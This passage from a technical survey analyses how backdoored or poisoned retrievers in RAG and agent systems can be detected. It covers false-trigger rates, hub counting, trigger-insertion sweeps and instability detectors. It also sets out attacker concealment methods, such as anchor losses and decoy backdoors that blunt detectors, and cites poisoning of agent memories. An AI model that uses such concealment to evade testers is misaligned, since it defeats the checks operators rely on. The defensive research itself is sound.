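The passages retrieved for clean queries can reveal tampering that does not show up in ranking scores, but mostly to someone who already knows which passages the attacker planted. In the published attacks, usually fewer than 3% of clean queries return a planted passage near the top of the ranking, though for one backdoored retriever the figure was 14%. A tester who doesn't know which passages were planted can look for one that keeps appearing for unrelated queries. That should work against an attack that promotes a single document, but not against one that plants thousands.

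### Correct passages with planted ones beside them

Top-k accuracy ignores planted passages. Safe retrieval accuracy, the stricter score from Long and colleagues, counts any query that returns one as a failure. The gap between the two scores is therefore the share of queries that return both:

$$\text{safe retrieval accuracy} = \text{top-}k\text{ accuracy} - \text{share of queries with a correct and a planted passage}$$

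The clearest example is the DPR model that Long and colleagues trained on poisoned data with only hard negatives as wrong passages. On clean WebQuestions queries, its top-5 accuracy was 60.24, compared with 59.50 for the clean reference. But it returned a planted passage in the top 5 for 14.47% of those queries, compared with 0.05% for the reference. WebQuestions has about 2,000 test questions, so that is roughly 290 questions compared with one.

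The published scores are enough to work out how the two outcomes overlap:

| Share of clean queries, top 5 | Planted passage returned | No planted passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage returned | 6.16% | 54.08% | 60.24% |
| No correct passage | 8.31% | 31.45% | 39.76% |
| Total | 14.47% | 85.53% | 100% |

Safe retrieval accuracy is 54.08% (top row), 5.4 points below the reference. This score understates the problem because another 8.31% of queries returned a planted passage and no correct one, and these already counted as failures. Planted passages appeared for 21% of the queries where the retriever found no correct passage and for 10% of the others, probably because they have less competition when no passage matches the query well.

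The gap widens when the retriever returns more passages. With 50 passages, the backdoored retriever nearly matches the reference on top-k accuracy (77.81 against 78.49) but scores much lower on safe retrieval accuracy (48.62 against 77.02). It returns at least one planted passage for 40.85% of clean queries.

The clean reference retriever was trained on a different mixture of wrong passages, so the accuracy comparison isn't quite fair. The difference matters much less for the 14.47% figure, because there is no obvious reason why a retriever trained without poisoned pairs would favor ungrammatical passages.

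Long and colleagues conclude that training on hard negatives alone suits an attacker who wants to do the most harm, while a mixture suits one who wants to stay hidden. In their scenario, however, the attacker only supplies the data and the victim picks the negatives. An attacker who poisons a public dataset therefore can't prevent some victims from training a retriever that shows planted passages to one ordinary user in seven.

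### How often planted passages appear

With the mixed negatives that Long and colleagues use for their main results, the false-trigger rates are much lower. The table gives the share of clean queries that return at least one of the 10,000 planted passages:

| Test set | Clean DPR, top 5 | Backdoored DPR, top 5 | Clean DPR, top 50 | Backdoored DPR, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.53% | 0.53% | 2.08% | 2.33% |
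| WebQuestions | 0.05% | 0.30% | 1.97% | 3.74% |
| CuratedTREC | 0.14% | 0.43% | 2.16% | 3.60% |
| TriviaQA | 0.11% | 0.79% | 1.58% | 4.72% |
| SQuAD | 0.20% | 1.46% | 1.77% | 6.12% |

The clean retriever's rates aren't zero because the planted passages are ordinary Wikipedia passages with errors added, and some of them are relevant to some questions. If a share $f$ of the collection is planted, and planted passages are as likely as any others to fill each place in the ranking, the chance of seeing at least one in the top k is

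$$1-(1-f)^k$$

Here $f$ is 0.048%, which gives 0.24% for the top 5 and 2.4% for the top 50. The clean retriever's rates are close to those values. On Natural Questions, the backdoored retriever's top-5 rate is no higher than the clean one's, although 18.92% of ungrammatical queries on that dataset return a planted passage. On SQuAD, its rate is seven times the clean retriever's in the top 5 and three and a half times in the top 50.

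Some of these false triggers may be real, because the clean queries are the original test questions, and people make grammatical mistakes when they type questions into search engines. A question with a natural error contains the trigger even if the researchers added nothing to it.

The rates rise with k for a simple reason, which Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, set out while working out which words make good triggers. Their attack leaves the retriever alone and plants a single document. Let $s_k(q)$ be the score of the last passage in the top k for query $q$. A planted passage with the vector $v$ gets in only if

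$$E_q(q)^{\top} v > s_k(q)$$

The attacker wants a planted passage to reach the top k for every triggered query and for no clean one. A larger k lowers the score a passage needs to be retrieved. In the earlier example, where the three passages scored 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, a planted passage that scored 0.70 would miss the top two but make the top three.

If a passage needed the same score to be retrieved for every query, the attacker would only need a flat boundary with the triggered queries' vectors on one side and the clean ones on the other. Chaudhari and colleagues looked for such a boundary for 198 words from MS MARCO queries, using 50 queries with each word and 50 without it. A linear classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly for nearly every word. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vectors have several hundred dimensions, enough for a flat boundary to separate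 almost any two groups of 50. When they ran the attack, only about half of the words worked, even by a lenient standard.

Xue and colleagues tested their ten planted passages on clean and triggered queries. The ranges below cover Natural Questions, MS MARCO and SQuAD. ANCE is another dense retriever, trained on MS MARCO.

| Unmodified retriever | Clean, top 1 | Clean, top 10 | Clean, top 50 | Triggered, top 1 | Triggered, top 50 |
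|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.05–0.21% | 0.12–0.54% | 1.34–1.97% | 98.2–99.8% | 100% |
| DPR | 0–0.06% | 0.11–0.29% | 0.17–0.40% | 13.9–22.8% | 35.6–91.4% |
| ANCE | 0.03–0.14% | 0.09–0.35% | 0.19–0.63% | 16.3–63.9% | 41.6–97.1% |

Xue and colleagues report that the ten planted passages make up 0.04% of the collection. At that share, chance alone would put a planted passage in the top 50 for 2.0% of queries. Contriever returns one for 1.34% of clean queries, which is no more often than chance, and DPR and ANCE do so much less often. But ten passages are 0.04% of only 25,000, and the full MS MARCO collection has more than 8 million. If Xue and colleagues searched the full collection, the chance rate would be about 0.006%, and Contriever's 1.34% would be a real side effect of the attack. In either case, a tester without the list of planted passages would struggle to notice them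 in the results.

When the attacker alters the weights to promote one existing document, the leak is larger. Xu and colleagues ran their search agent on 1,000 clean questions from each dataset and recorded when the article on Pavia Cathedral appeared in the top 3:

| Dataset and retriever | Article returned at least once | Article returned in every search | Searches with the article in first place |
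|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 2.7% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

The unmodified retrievers never returned the article for any of these questions. With the trigger, the backdoored ones returned it for at least 99.9%.

The last two columns show that when the article is retrieved, it rarely ranks third. Of the 26 HotpotQA questions that returned it with E5, 22 returned it in every search the agent made. For these questions the backdoor seems to activate fully, as though they contained the trigger. The agent may be adding the trigger itself, since the retriever receives the user's question joined to a search query that the agent writes. For example, the agent might turn "Who wrote *Emma*?" into a search for "author of *Emma*", which contains the trigger. Alternatively, questions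 about writers and books may lie close enough to "author" in the vector space to activate the backdoor. Xu and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

### Reports that give no rate for clean queries

Chaudhari and colleagues attack RAG systems with a planted document that a trigger word in the query is meant to retrieve. They report a "retrieval failure rate" of 0% to 16.7% with Contriever and five passages. This is the share of triggered queries that miss the planted document, so a low rate means a strong attack and doesn't measure behavior on clean queries. For a clean query, they show an example from NVIDIA's ChatRTX, a program that answers questions about a user's own files. The collection was about 50,000 emails and the trigger was "credit". A question about finance tips that lacked the word did not return the planted document. One such example is compatible with almost any false-trigger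 rate.

AgentPoison, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), plants fake past experiences in the memory of AI agents that drive cars, answer questions or handle medical records. On average, 81.2% of triggered queries retrieved only planted items, which is a stricter measure of retrieval success than the usual one. For clean queries, the main results give only the agent's accuracy at its task, which ranged from 4.0 points below the unattacked agent to 3.3 points above it across the twelve combinations of agent, language model and retriever.

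In principle, those drops put a lower limit on the false-trigger rate. AgentPoison doesn't alter the retriever, so, as with Xue and colleagues' attack, its clean accuracy can't fall by more than that rate. A real drop of 4.0 points would mean that at least 4% of clean queries returned a planted item. But fake memories are unlikely to have caused a gain of 3.3 points. The gain suggests that ordinary variation between runs is about as large as the drop.

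### Counting how often each passage appears

Everyone who computed these rates knew which passages to look for. To a buyer who doesn't know, one planted passage among five looks like any other poor search result. The buyer can still check whether the same passage keeps appearing for unrelated queries.

Such passages are called hubs. Hubness is the tendency, common when vectors have many dimensions, for a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. The standard count for a passage $p$ is

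$$N_k(p) = \text{number of queries whose top } k \text{ contains } p$$

Each query retrieves $k$ passages, so $|Q|$ queries retrieve each passage in a collection of $|C|$ an average of $k|Q|/|C|$ times. With 1,000 queries, $k = 3$ and 21 million passages, the queries retrieve 3,000 passages in total, counting repeats, and the average is 0.00014. Nearly every passage is never retrieved, and most of the rest should be retrieved once or twice.

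The procedure takes little effort. The tester runs the queries, saves the identifiers of the returned passages (which the current MTEB software can do), counts how often each passage appears and sorts the passages by count. Someone then reads the queries behind the highest counts, because a passage can appear often for a legitimate reason, as when an article on Lake Victoria is returned for twenty questions about the lake.

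In Xu and colleagues' tests, the article on Pavia Cathedral would have been retrieved for 18 to 27 clean questions. The agent searched about one and a half to two times per question, which adds a few thousand places to the calculation above, but the article's count is still thousands of times the average. Anyone who sorted the articles by count would probably find it near the top, and would struggle to explain why a question about a film or a footballer had returned it.

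A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't remove triggered queries from the test set, and leaving them in can help expose the backdoor. About 8 in 1,000 TriviaQA questions contain "author", too few to change the average score much. But if natural triggers work as reliably as inserted ones, all 8 return the same article, which would be odd enough to notice even if the backdoor never activated on a clean query. The saved results of a benchmark run can therefore contain good evidence of this backdoor even when the score doesn't, provided the benchmark's collection includes the article.

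Honest retrievers have hubs too, so nobody can say how high a count is suspicious without a comparison. Any other retriever could provide one, because a hub created by altering one model's weights has no reason to appear in another's results. Passages tuned against an unmodified retriever are also unlikely to appear in the results of other retrievers. Chaudhari and colleagues found that a document tuned for Contriever reached the top 5 for 16% of triggered queries with a fine-tuned version of Contriever, and for none with DPR or ANCE. But honest hubs also differ from one retriever to the next, so a hub found in just one retriever is only a reason to read the passage.

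Counting how often each passage is retrieved also fails when the attacker has many passages or promotes none in particular. On SQuAD, Long and colleagues' backdoored DPR returned a planted passage in the top 5 for about 150 of roughly 10,600 clean queries. If those appearances were spread evenly over 10,000 planted passages, hardly any passage would appear twice. Long and colleagues don't report whether a few passages account for most of the appearances, which would make those passages easier to find by counting.

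Xue and colleagues' ten passages are hidden in a different way. With Contriever, a thousand clean queries would return them 13 to 20 times in total at top 50, or once or twice per passage. The average passage in a collection of 25,000 would appear twice, so the planted ones would look typical.

Xu and colleagues' untargeted attack, which pushes useful evidence down the rankings, would also leave no hub, because its training promotes a different irrelevant passage for each question. An attacker who wants to promote one message could spread it over several documents, which would lower the count for each.

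### Overlap with a clean reference

A tester with a clean reference can compare the two retrievers' results query by query. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of passages that they return for the same query, the usual measure is the Jaccard similarity,

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

When two sets of five passages have four in common, $J$ is 4/6, or 0.67. Xu and colleagues use $J$ differently, to separate triggered queries from clean ones. They compare one retriever's results for a query before and after inserting a harmless word. They say explicitly that this does not determine whether a model has a backdoor.

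The average overlap between two models' retrieved passages is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor affects clean queries only by occasionally letting in a planted passage. On SQuAD, it would affect 1.46% of queries and replace about one of the top five passages in each, so average overlap would fall by 0.3 percentage points. Even for the retriever with the 14.47% rate, it would fall by only about 3 points. If two training runs without backdoors shared four of their top five passages on average, their overlap would already be 20 points below 100%, and the backdoor's effect would be too small to stand out.

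Overlap is more useful when the supplier claims to have changed almost nothing. If a contractor says it only converted a retriever to a faster format, the old and new versions should return nearly identical passages, and a few dozen queries with completely different results would need an explanation. Identical benchmark scores wouldn't rule out such queries, since gains on some queries can offset losses on others.

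Examining individual differences between the suspect's results and the reference's is better than averaging them. For each query, the tester lists the passages that only the suspect returns, then counts how often each passage appears across all queries. Retraining without a backdoor should produce a list with few repeats, whereas with the backdoor the Pavia article would appear about 20 times.

When there is no single target, the tester has to read a sample. Assuming one newcomer per query, about 1.5% of the newcomers on SQuAD would be planted, so a sample of 100 would contain one or two. For the retriever trained on hard negatives alone, about 14% would be planted, and a sample of 20 would include at least one 95% of the time. The tester would still have to recognise the planted passage, which is easy for a skirt advertisement but hard for a Wikipedia paragraph with a few wrong prepositions.

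None of this helps against an attacker who tampers only with the collection, because the suspect and the reference are then the same model. The tester can instead run one retriever over both the current collection and an older copy that predates any tampering. The newcomers are then all passages added since that copy was made. Based on Xue and colleagues' results, fewer than 6 in 1,000 clean queries would have a planted newcomer in the top 10. In a collection that grows every day, legitimate newcomers would far outnumber planted ones.

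### Shifts in similarity scores

Similarity scores can change even when the ranking stays the same, as in the earlier example of a clean query whose vector shifted slightly during backdoor training. A tester who compared the raw scores would see the change.

Two clean retrievers can put their scores on different scales, so a difference in raw scores may mean nothing. Margins, which Xu and colleagues define as the difference between two passages' scores for the same query, are a little better because a constant added to all the scores cancels out. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes margins, which is how it improves a ranking. A tester would need several clean models to learn how much change is normal, just as with benchmark scores.

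The planted passages' own scores offer no shortcut. One might expect a planted passage to score suspiciously high for everything, and some attacks do produce passages like that. Trigger-conditioned passages are the opposite, because both Xue and colleagues and Chaudhari and colleagues tune theirs for low similarity to clean queries as well as high similarity to triggered ones. The loss in *Phantom* for a planted passage $p$ is the average over sample queries $q$ of

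$$\text{sim}(p,\,q) - \text{sim}(p,\,q\text{ with trigger})$$

and the attacker makes it as small as possible. If anything, such a passage should score unusually low for clean queries. That doesn't single it out, because the same is true of most of any large collection. The top 50 for 1,000 queries contain at most 50,000 different passages, or 0.24% of 21 million, and the other 99.76% never appear.

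An attacker who alters the weights can also limit the shift directly. One of the optional concealment steps that Xu and colleagues tried includes an anchor, a loss that grows as a query's vector moves away from the one the original clean retriever computes:

$$\text{anchor loss} = \text{average of } 1-\cos(\text{new vector},\ \text{original vector})$$

The anchor had a small weight and was combined with other terms, so the results don't show what it achieves by itself. After the step, the target article still reached the top 3 for at least 98.8% of triggered questions. An attacker who expected buyers to compare scores or overlap could apply a much heavier anchor to clean queries only. Like the clean loss, this would tend to reduce any change that a clean-query comparison could detect.

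### What it means to find nothing

Suppose that a tester does have a way to recognise planted passages, runs $n$ clean queries and finds none. The false-trigger rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is $r$ and the queries are independent, the probability of finding nothing is $(1-r)^n$. Rates for which this is below 5% can be ruled out with 95% confidence, so the upper limit is

$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

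The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. A thousand queries without a hit therefore exclude only rates above 0.3%. Without a hit, the smallest test set in BEIR, with 49 queries, excludes only rates above 5.9%, and the largest, with 13,145, excludes rates above 0.023%. By the exact formula, the single ChatRTX example excludes only rates above 95%.

The same formula shows how many queries a tester needs to have a 95% chance of at least one hit, which is about $3/r$:

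| Measured false-trigger rate | Chance that 1,000 clean queries show nothing | Queries needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (Xue and colleagues, Contriever, MS MARCO, top 1) | 61% | 5,990 |
| 0.21% (same, Natural Questions, top 1) | 12% | 1,425 |
| 0.30% (Long and colleagues, WebQuestions, top 5) | 5% | 997 |
| 1.46% (same, SQuAD, top 5) | under 0.001% | 204 |
| 1.8% (Xu and colleagues, TriviaQA, Contriever, top 3) | under 0.001% | 165 |

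A few hundred queries are thus enough to encounter the leakier backdoors at least once, but a tester who relies on repetition needs several times as many to reach a count of 20.

The limit also holds only for queries like the ones in the test, which may contain fewer grammatical errors than the questions a company's customers type.

A backdoor can have a false-trigger rate of zero on clean queries and still work. When Xue and colleagues tested DPR, no clean query from Natural Questions or MS MARCO returned a planted passage in first place, but 13.9% of triggered queries from Natural Questions and 22.8% from MS MARCO did.

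## Can changing the test queries expose the backdoor?

Changing the test queries can expose a backdoor with some triggers. A tester who can only send queries and read the results can regroup the test queries, insert words or errors into them, rewrite them or hide parts of them. Inserting the right word can make a backdoor almost unmistakable. But the tester has to find the trigger or something close to it, and usually needs a clean retriever for comparison, because clean retrievers also do worse on altered queries.

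### Scoring groups of queries separately

Slicing means computing a separate score for each group of test queries that share a word, a topic or a type of error. A trigger in 0.8% of the queries hardly changes the overall average, but the score for the group of queries that contain it reflects the full damage.

For example, Xu and colleagues tested retrievers with the untargeted backdoor, which buries useful evidence but hardly changes F1 on clean questions. For each dataset, they used 90 ordinary questions that already contained "author", such as "Who is the author of ...?", without inserting anything. The agent could search up to three times.

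| Dataset and retriever | F1, original | F1, backdoored | Drop | Exact answers out of 90, original | Exact answers out of 90, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 56.43 | 21.71 | 34.7 | 39 | 11 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 55.77 | 24.89 | 30.9 | 38 | 14 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 82.54 | 66.74 | 15.8 | 70 | 56 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 81.07 | 67.17 | 13.9 | 69 | 58 |

The clean reference matters more on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, the backdoored E5 had an F1 of 66.74 on "author" questions and 72.35 on trigger-free ones. The original E5 scored 82.54 on the "author" questions, so they are easier than the trigger-free ones. Without that reference, a tester might attribute the 5.6-point gap to "author" questions being slightly harder. On HotpotQA, the backdoored E5 scored 21.71 on "author" questions and 53.99 on trigger-free ones, which would look wrong even without a reference.

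*FreaAI* (2021), a method for finding a model's weak spots, compares the model's accuracy on each group of records with its accuracy on the whole test set, not with another model's accuracy. It computes the probability that a random group of the same size would have so few correct answers. In its worked example, a classifier is right on 14 of 21 records in one group (66.7%) and on 230 of all 300 (76.7%). A random group of 21 would do at least as badly about one time in five, so the ten-point gap is weak evidence that the classifier does worse on that kind of record.

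### The cost of trying thousands of groups

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to try many groups. If they try 5,000, covering words, word pairs and topics, a retriever as good as the reference would produce about 250 false alarms at the usual 5% level. The Bonferroni correction described earlier lowers the threshold to 5%/5,000, or 0.001%.

The E5 result on TriviaQA doesn't meet it. The backdoored retriever turned 70 exact answers into 56. Xu and colleagues don't report how many individual questions changed, so suppose it lost 20 answers and gained 6. If the two retrievers were equally good, each of those 26 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With $c$ changes, of which the smaller group has $g$, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

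$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{g}\binom{c}{i}\frac{1}{2^{c}}$$

which gives 0.9%. That is good evidence for someone who had planned to check only "author", but it misses the corrected threshold by a factor of more than 900. The HotpotQA result does pass. If E5 lost 31 answers there and gained 3, the chance is about 0.00008%.

Small groups of questions can't reach the 0.001% threshold. The 1,000-question TriviaQA sample had 8 "author" questions, and even if all 8 went from right to wrong, $p$ would be 0.8%. Getting below 0.001% takes at least 18 changed questions, even if they all change in the same direction.

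According to the earlier formula for statistical power, a tester who checks only "author" needs about 86 questions containing that word to have an 80% chance of detecting the TriviaQA loss. A tester who checks 5,000 groups needs about 300 such questions. Because the word appears in 0.8% of questions, the full test set would need roughly 11,000 questions in the first case and 38,000 in the second. The larger set would be almost three times the size of BEIR's largest test set.

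*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes a search that takes less work. It uses false discovery control, which tolerates some false alarms but limits their expected share among the groups it flags. The tester can then write new queries for the worst groups and test again. The retest matters because *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) reports that a model that does badly on an automatically found group often does fine on a complete set of examples of the same concept.

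A tester can also slice queries by word without relevance judgements, using past queries from the buyer's users. For each word, the tester computes the average overlap between the passages the suspect and the reference return. If a backdoor puts one fixed article into every top 3 for "author", at most two passages can match the reference's, so the overlap is at most two of four distinct passages, or 0.5. Whether that stands out depends on how much the two retrievers agree on other words.

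Honest fine-tuning could cause a confirmed weakness, just as it could cause a drop in the overall score. Slicing can only find triggers that occur in the queries, so it would miss a rare token such as "cf".

### Inserting words

Instead of waiting for the trigger to turn up, a tester can put candidate words into the queries:

1. Take a small set of ordinary queries.
2. Insert one candidate word into all of them.
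3. Run the altered queries through the suspect and the clean reference.
4. Record how much each retriever's score falls and whether one passage keeps appearing.
5. Repeat with the next candidate.

The score to compare is the excess loss:

$$\text{excess loss} = (\text{suspect, clean} - \text{suspect, altered}) - (\text{reference, clean} - \text{reference, altered})$$

If the suspect falls from 60 to 40 and the reference from 60 to 48, the excess loss is 8 points, not 20.

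A backdoor that promotes one document is the easiest to find by changing the queries, and the tester doesn't need relevance judgements. Xu and colleagues' retrievers returned the Pavia Cathedral article for nearly every question with "author" inserted. A typical retriever has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so trying each token in 20 queries takes 600,000 searches, or ten minutes on a system that handles 1,000 per second. A token that makes the retriever return the same article for 20 unrelated queries would stand out, though the article may be a reasonable result if the token is a word like "cathedral".

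The same sweep can find trigger-conditioned passages even if the retriever is unmodified, as long as the tester searches the buyer's own collection.

Untargeted backdoors take more queries to detect, because they show up as a fall in accuracy rather than a repeated passage. With 20 queries, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two retrievers could easily exceed ten percentage points.

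Nobody seems to have published a full vocabulary sweep on backdoored retrievers, but *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports one on language models. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models, including some that answer harmful requests when the prompt contains "pls". For each of 28 combinations of model and attack, they inserted about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 combinations and in the top three in 17.

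Those results probably overstate how well the method works. Hughes and colleagues always included the trigger among the candidates and placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, which a real tester wouldn't know how to do. But some of the failures came from backdoors that the model had barely learned, and in others almost any token had the same effect as the trigger. In one model, 97% of random tokens made the safety classifier label a harmful prompt as safe, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was meaningless. Similar false positives occur in retrievers because some words worsen any retriever's search results, but subtracting the reference's loss removes most of them.

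Testers can't feasibly try every longer trigger. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 900 million ordered pairs and about $8\times10^{17}$ sequences of four, the length of "Can you tell me" without its question mark. Testers can try a list of common phrases instead, but they will miss any trigger not on the list.

Topic triggers are in some ways easier to find, because a related topic can also set off the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained one model with various phrases for Joe Biden as triggers. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which they had not used in training, also set off the backdoor, in up to 97% of prompts. But when the trigger was any discussion of a particular person, with no fixed wording, they thought a token search would miss it unless the tester already suspected that person.

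### Inserting errors, with a control

For a backdoor triggered by grammatical mistakes, the tester adds mistakes to the queries. The reference is essential here because any retriever finds a garbled query harder. The table shows how much retrieval scores fall, as a share of the score on clean queries:

| Retriever | Backdoored? | Change to the queries | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Natural Questions | no | 10% typos | 22.5% |
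| BGE, Natural Questions | no | 10% typos | 22.5% |
| Recent dense retrievers, MS MARCO | no | misspellings | 18–26% |
| Contriever, average of several datasets | no | typos | 22.2% |
| ModernBERT Embed, same datasets | no | typos | 14.8% |
| DPR, five datasets | yes | grammatical errors | 18–33% |

The first two rows come from *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), the third from *Lost in Decoding?* (2026) and the next two from *Out of Style* (2025). The last is calculated from the main results of Long and colleagues, who report top-5 accuracy on ungrammatical queries for the backdoored DPR but not the clean one. The backdoored model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 67.37 to 47.89. Without the clean DPR's figure, we can't say how much of that 19-point loss comes from the backdoor.

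The backdoor could still have had an effect even though the rows overlap, because typos and grammatical errors do different amounts of damage. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), a system using an untampered Contriever answered 27.6% of the original SQuAD questions correctly, 24.4% when they had grammatical errors and 17.6% when they had spelling errors. If DPR reacts similarly, a clean copy should lose less from grammatical errors than the typo results suggest, and more of the 19 points would be due to the backdoor.

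Long and colleagues do include the control in an appendix on Contriever, using attack success instead of accuracy. The table gives the share of ungrammatical queries that returned a planted passage:

| Passages returned | Clean Contriever | Backdoored Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38% | 3.19% |
| 10 | 3.45% | 15.90% |
| 25 | 8.86% | 35.54% |

About a fifth of the backdoored model's 15.90% would therefore have happened without the backdoor. Chance explains only part of the clean model's rate. If planted passages made up 0.048% of the collection, as in the main experiment, random retrieval would put one in the top 10 for only 0.5% of queries. Perhaps even a clean Contriever slightly prefers ungrammatical passages for ungrammatical queries.

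A buyer without a list of planted passages can't compute these rates and has to rely on the excess loss in accuracy. That loss may be small on a benchmark's collection, where the attacker's passages can't displace the correct ones.

The choice of reference can also create or hide an excess loss. Neither Contriever nor ModernBERT Embed has a backdoor, yet their losses from typos differ by more than seven percentage points. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) found that four untampered retrievers reacted very differently to altered queries. As with clean scores, the best reference is therefore a clean fine-tune of the same base model. The errors are also random, so a tester should repeat the test with several sets of them. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) averages over five sets.

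The type of error also matters. Long and colleagues trained separate backdoors on WebQuestions that respond to a single type, and measured attack success in the top 5:

| Error used as the trigger | Attack success, top 5 |
|---|---|
| Wrong verb form | 20.37% |
| Wrong word choice (a synonym) | 20.18% |
| Wrong or missing article | 13.19% |
| Singular and plural confused | 8.96% |
| Wrong preposition | 2.22% |

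Their full list has 27 types of change. Testing each type separately avoids diluting the effect of any one, and the significance threshold, corrected for 27 tests, is a manageable 5%/27, or about 0.2%. Synonym swaps are easy to overlook because the new query may contain no grammatical mistake.

### Rewriting the query

Paraphrasing removes triggers instead of adding them. Long and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite the ungrammatical queries and then searched again:

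| Queries | Attack success, top 5 | Attack success, top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.15% | 1.43% |
| With grammatical errors | 6.59% | 15.26% |
| The same queries, rewritten | 0.10% | 1.33% |

Rewriting the queries brought the rate down to the level of clean queries. This makes it a good defence against this particular trigger, even if the operator doesn't know the retriever has a backdoor. Long and colleagues doubt that it is practical, because developers would have to set it up in advance and it may change a query's meaning.

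To test for a backdoor, the operator can search with both the original and the rewritten query and look for large changes in the results, especially passages that disappear after rewriting. Retrievers without a backdoor also return different passages for different wordings, so the operator again needs a clean reference to judge how much change is normal.

Rewriting queries works less well for other triggers. If the trigger is a topic such as nutrition, it remains after rewriting. With "author" as the trigger, rewriting "Who is the author of *Emma*?" as "Who wrote *Emma*?" removes it, but the model could just as well rewrite the second question as the first and add the trigger to a clean query.

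Some attacks still work when the test queries are reworded. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studies planted text that the attacker tunes to rank highly for particular questions. Across 11 datasets, paraphrasing the questions usually reduced retrieval of this text by less than 10%. When the attacker tuned the text against several rewordings of each question, retrieval matched or exceeded its original level.

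### Masking one word at a time

Xue and colleagues propose a test for their own attack, which plants passages and leaves the retriever unmodified. The operator replaces each token of a query in turn with a blank marker and measures how far the retrieved passage's similarity score falls. A planted passage's score depends on the trigger word, so it should fall sharply when that word is hidden. Hiding any single word of a clean query should lower the score less, because a good match depends on the whole question.

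Suppose a planted passage scores 0.90 for "Analyze Trump's immigration policy". Hiding "immigration" might lower the score to 0.85 and hiding "Trump" to 0.40. For a question about the depth of a lake, hiding any one word might lower the best passage's score from 0.90 to between 0.75 and 0.85. The largest fall is 0.50 for the triggered query and 0.15 for the clean one.

If a trigger is two tokens long and only one is hidden, the other often keeps the planted passage's score high. Hiding two tokens at a time restores the contrast between triggered and clean queries, but the operator doesn't know how long the trigger is. A ten-token query has 10 single tokens, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to try. Hiding more tokens also damages clean queries more, so their scores begin to overlap with those of triggered queries. Xue and colleagues show these patterns only in charts and give no detection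 rates.

*Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes the same limit in a similar test for language models, which deletes one word at a time and measures how much the reply changes. The test can handle only one-word triggers. It would probably also have trouble when the trigger is a topic, since deleting "Trump" leaves the topic intact in a query that also mentions red states.

### Watching for unstable results

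Xu and colleagues adapted three detectors that alter each incoming query slightly and measure the reaction:

- Top-k instability inserts one harmless word, such as "please" or "briefly", and measures how many of the returned passages change, as one minus the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. It does this with eight words and averages the results.
- RAP, short for robustness-aware perturbations, inserts the same eight words but measures how far the query's vector moves. It flags queries whose movement is far from the typical value, in either direction.
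- STRIP joins the first half of the query to the second halves of eight other queries. It then measures how varied the returned passages are, and again flags unusual values in either direction.

Xu and colleagues tried the detectors on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, 30 of which contained "author". They report each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen triggered query a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 50% is chance, and both 100% and 0% are perfect separation, since a detector that always ranks the two the wrong way round can be reversed. They therefore score each detector by its distance from 50%, which is at most 50 points.

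The last column of the table is a rough conversion, which assumes that the scores of triggered and clean queries follow bell curves of equal width and that the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of clean queries, or about 49 queries here.

| Detector | Distance from chance, untargeted backdoor | Distance from chance, targeted backdoor | Triggered queries caught out of 30, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
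| Top-k instability | 44.63 | 33.95 | about 22 |
| STRIP | 20.59 | 22.31 | about 6 |
| RAP | 11.35 | 6.33 | about 3 |

Only top-k instability would be much use, and about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. It also needs eight extra searches for every query. The experiment used a pool of roughly 50,000 passages rather than all of Wikipedia, so the figures may differ in a full system.

An operator also needs to know whether to suspect unusually stable queries or unusually unstable ones. For the targeted backdoor, the AUROC of top-k instability was 16.05, so triggered queries were usually more stable than clean ones, probably because the Pavia Cathedral article stays in the results whatever word the detector inserts. An operator who investigated only the least stable queries would miss nearly all the triggered ones.

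An attacker can also weaken the signal. Xu and colleagues did this by adding a decoy backdoor with a different trigger and then briefly training the decoy away. For the untargeted attack, this reduced the distance for top-k instability from 44.63 to 14.66 and changed the F1 on triggered questions by at most 0.9 points. By the same rough conversion, the detector would then catch about 4 of the 30.

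The targeted backdoor was harder to hide. One version of the decoy step lowered its distance from 33.95 to 26.06, and further training that made clean and triggered queries react similarly to inserted words lowered it to 17.01. The attack also became weaker, with F1 on triggered HotpotQA questions rising from 26.27 to 36.36. Seven of the eight words used in that training were also among the eight that the detector inserts, so an operator who inserted different words might detect the backdoor more easily.

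None of the three detectors can show that a model is clean before use. They rank queries within a single retriever, so an operator who always flags the most unusual 5% will also flag 5% of the queries to a clean retriever. If no triggered query has arrived yet, they have nothing to detect. Paraphrasing and masking have the same limitation. To test the model in advance, the tester has to supply the triggers. Replacing the eight harmless words used to measure top-k instability with a whole vocabulary turns that test into the insertion sweep described above.

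### Which triggers each test can reach

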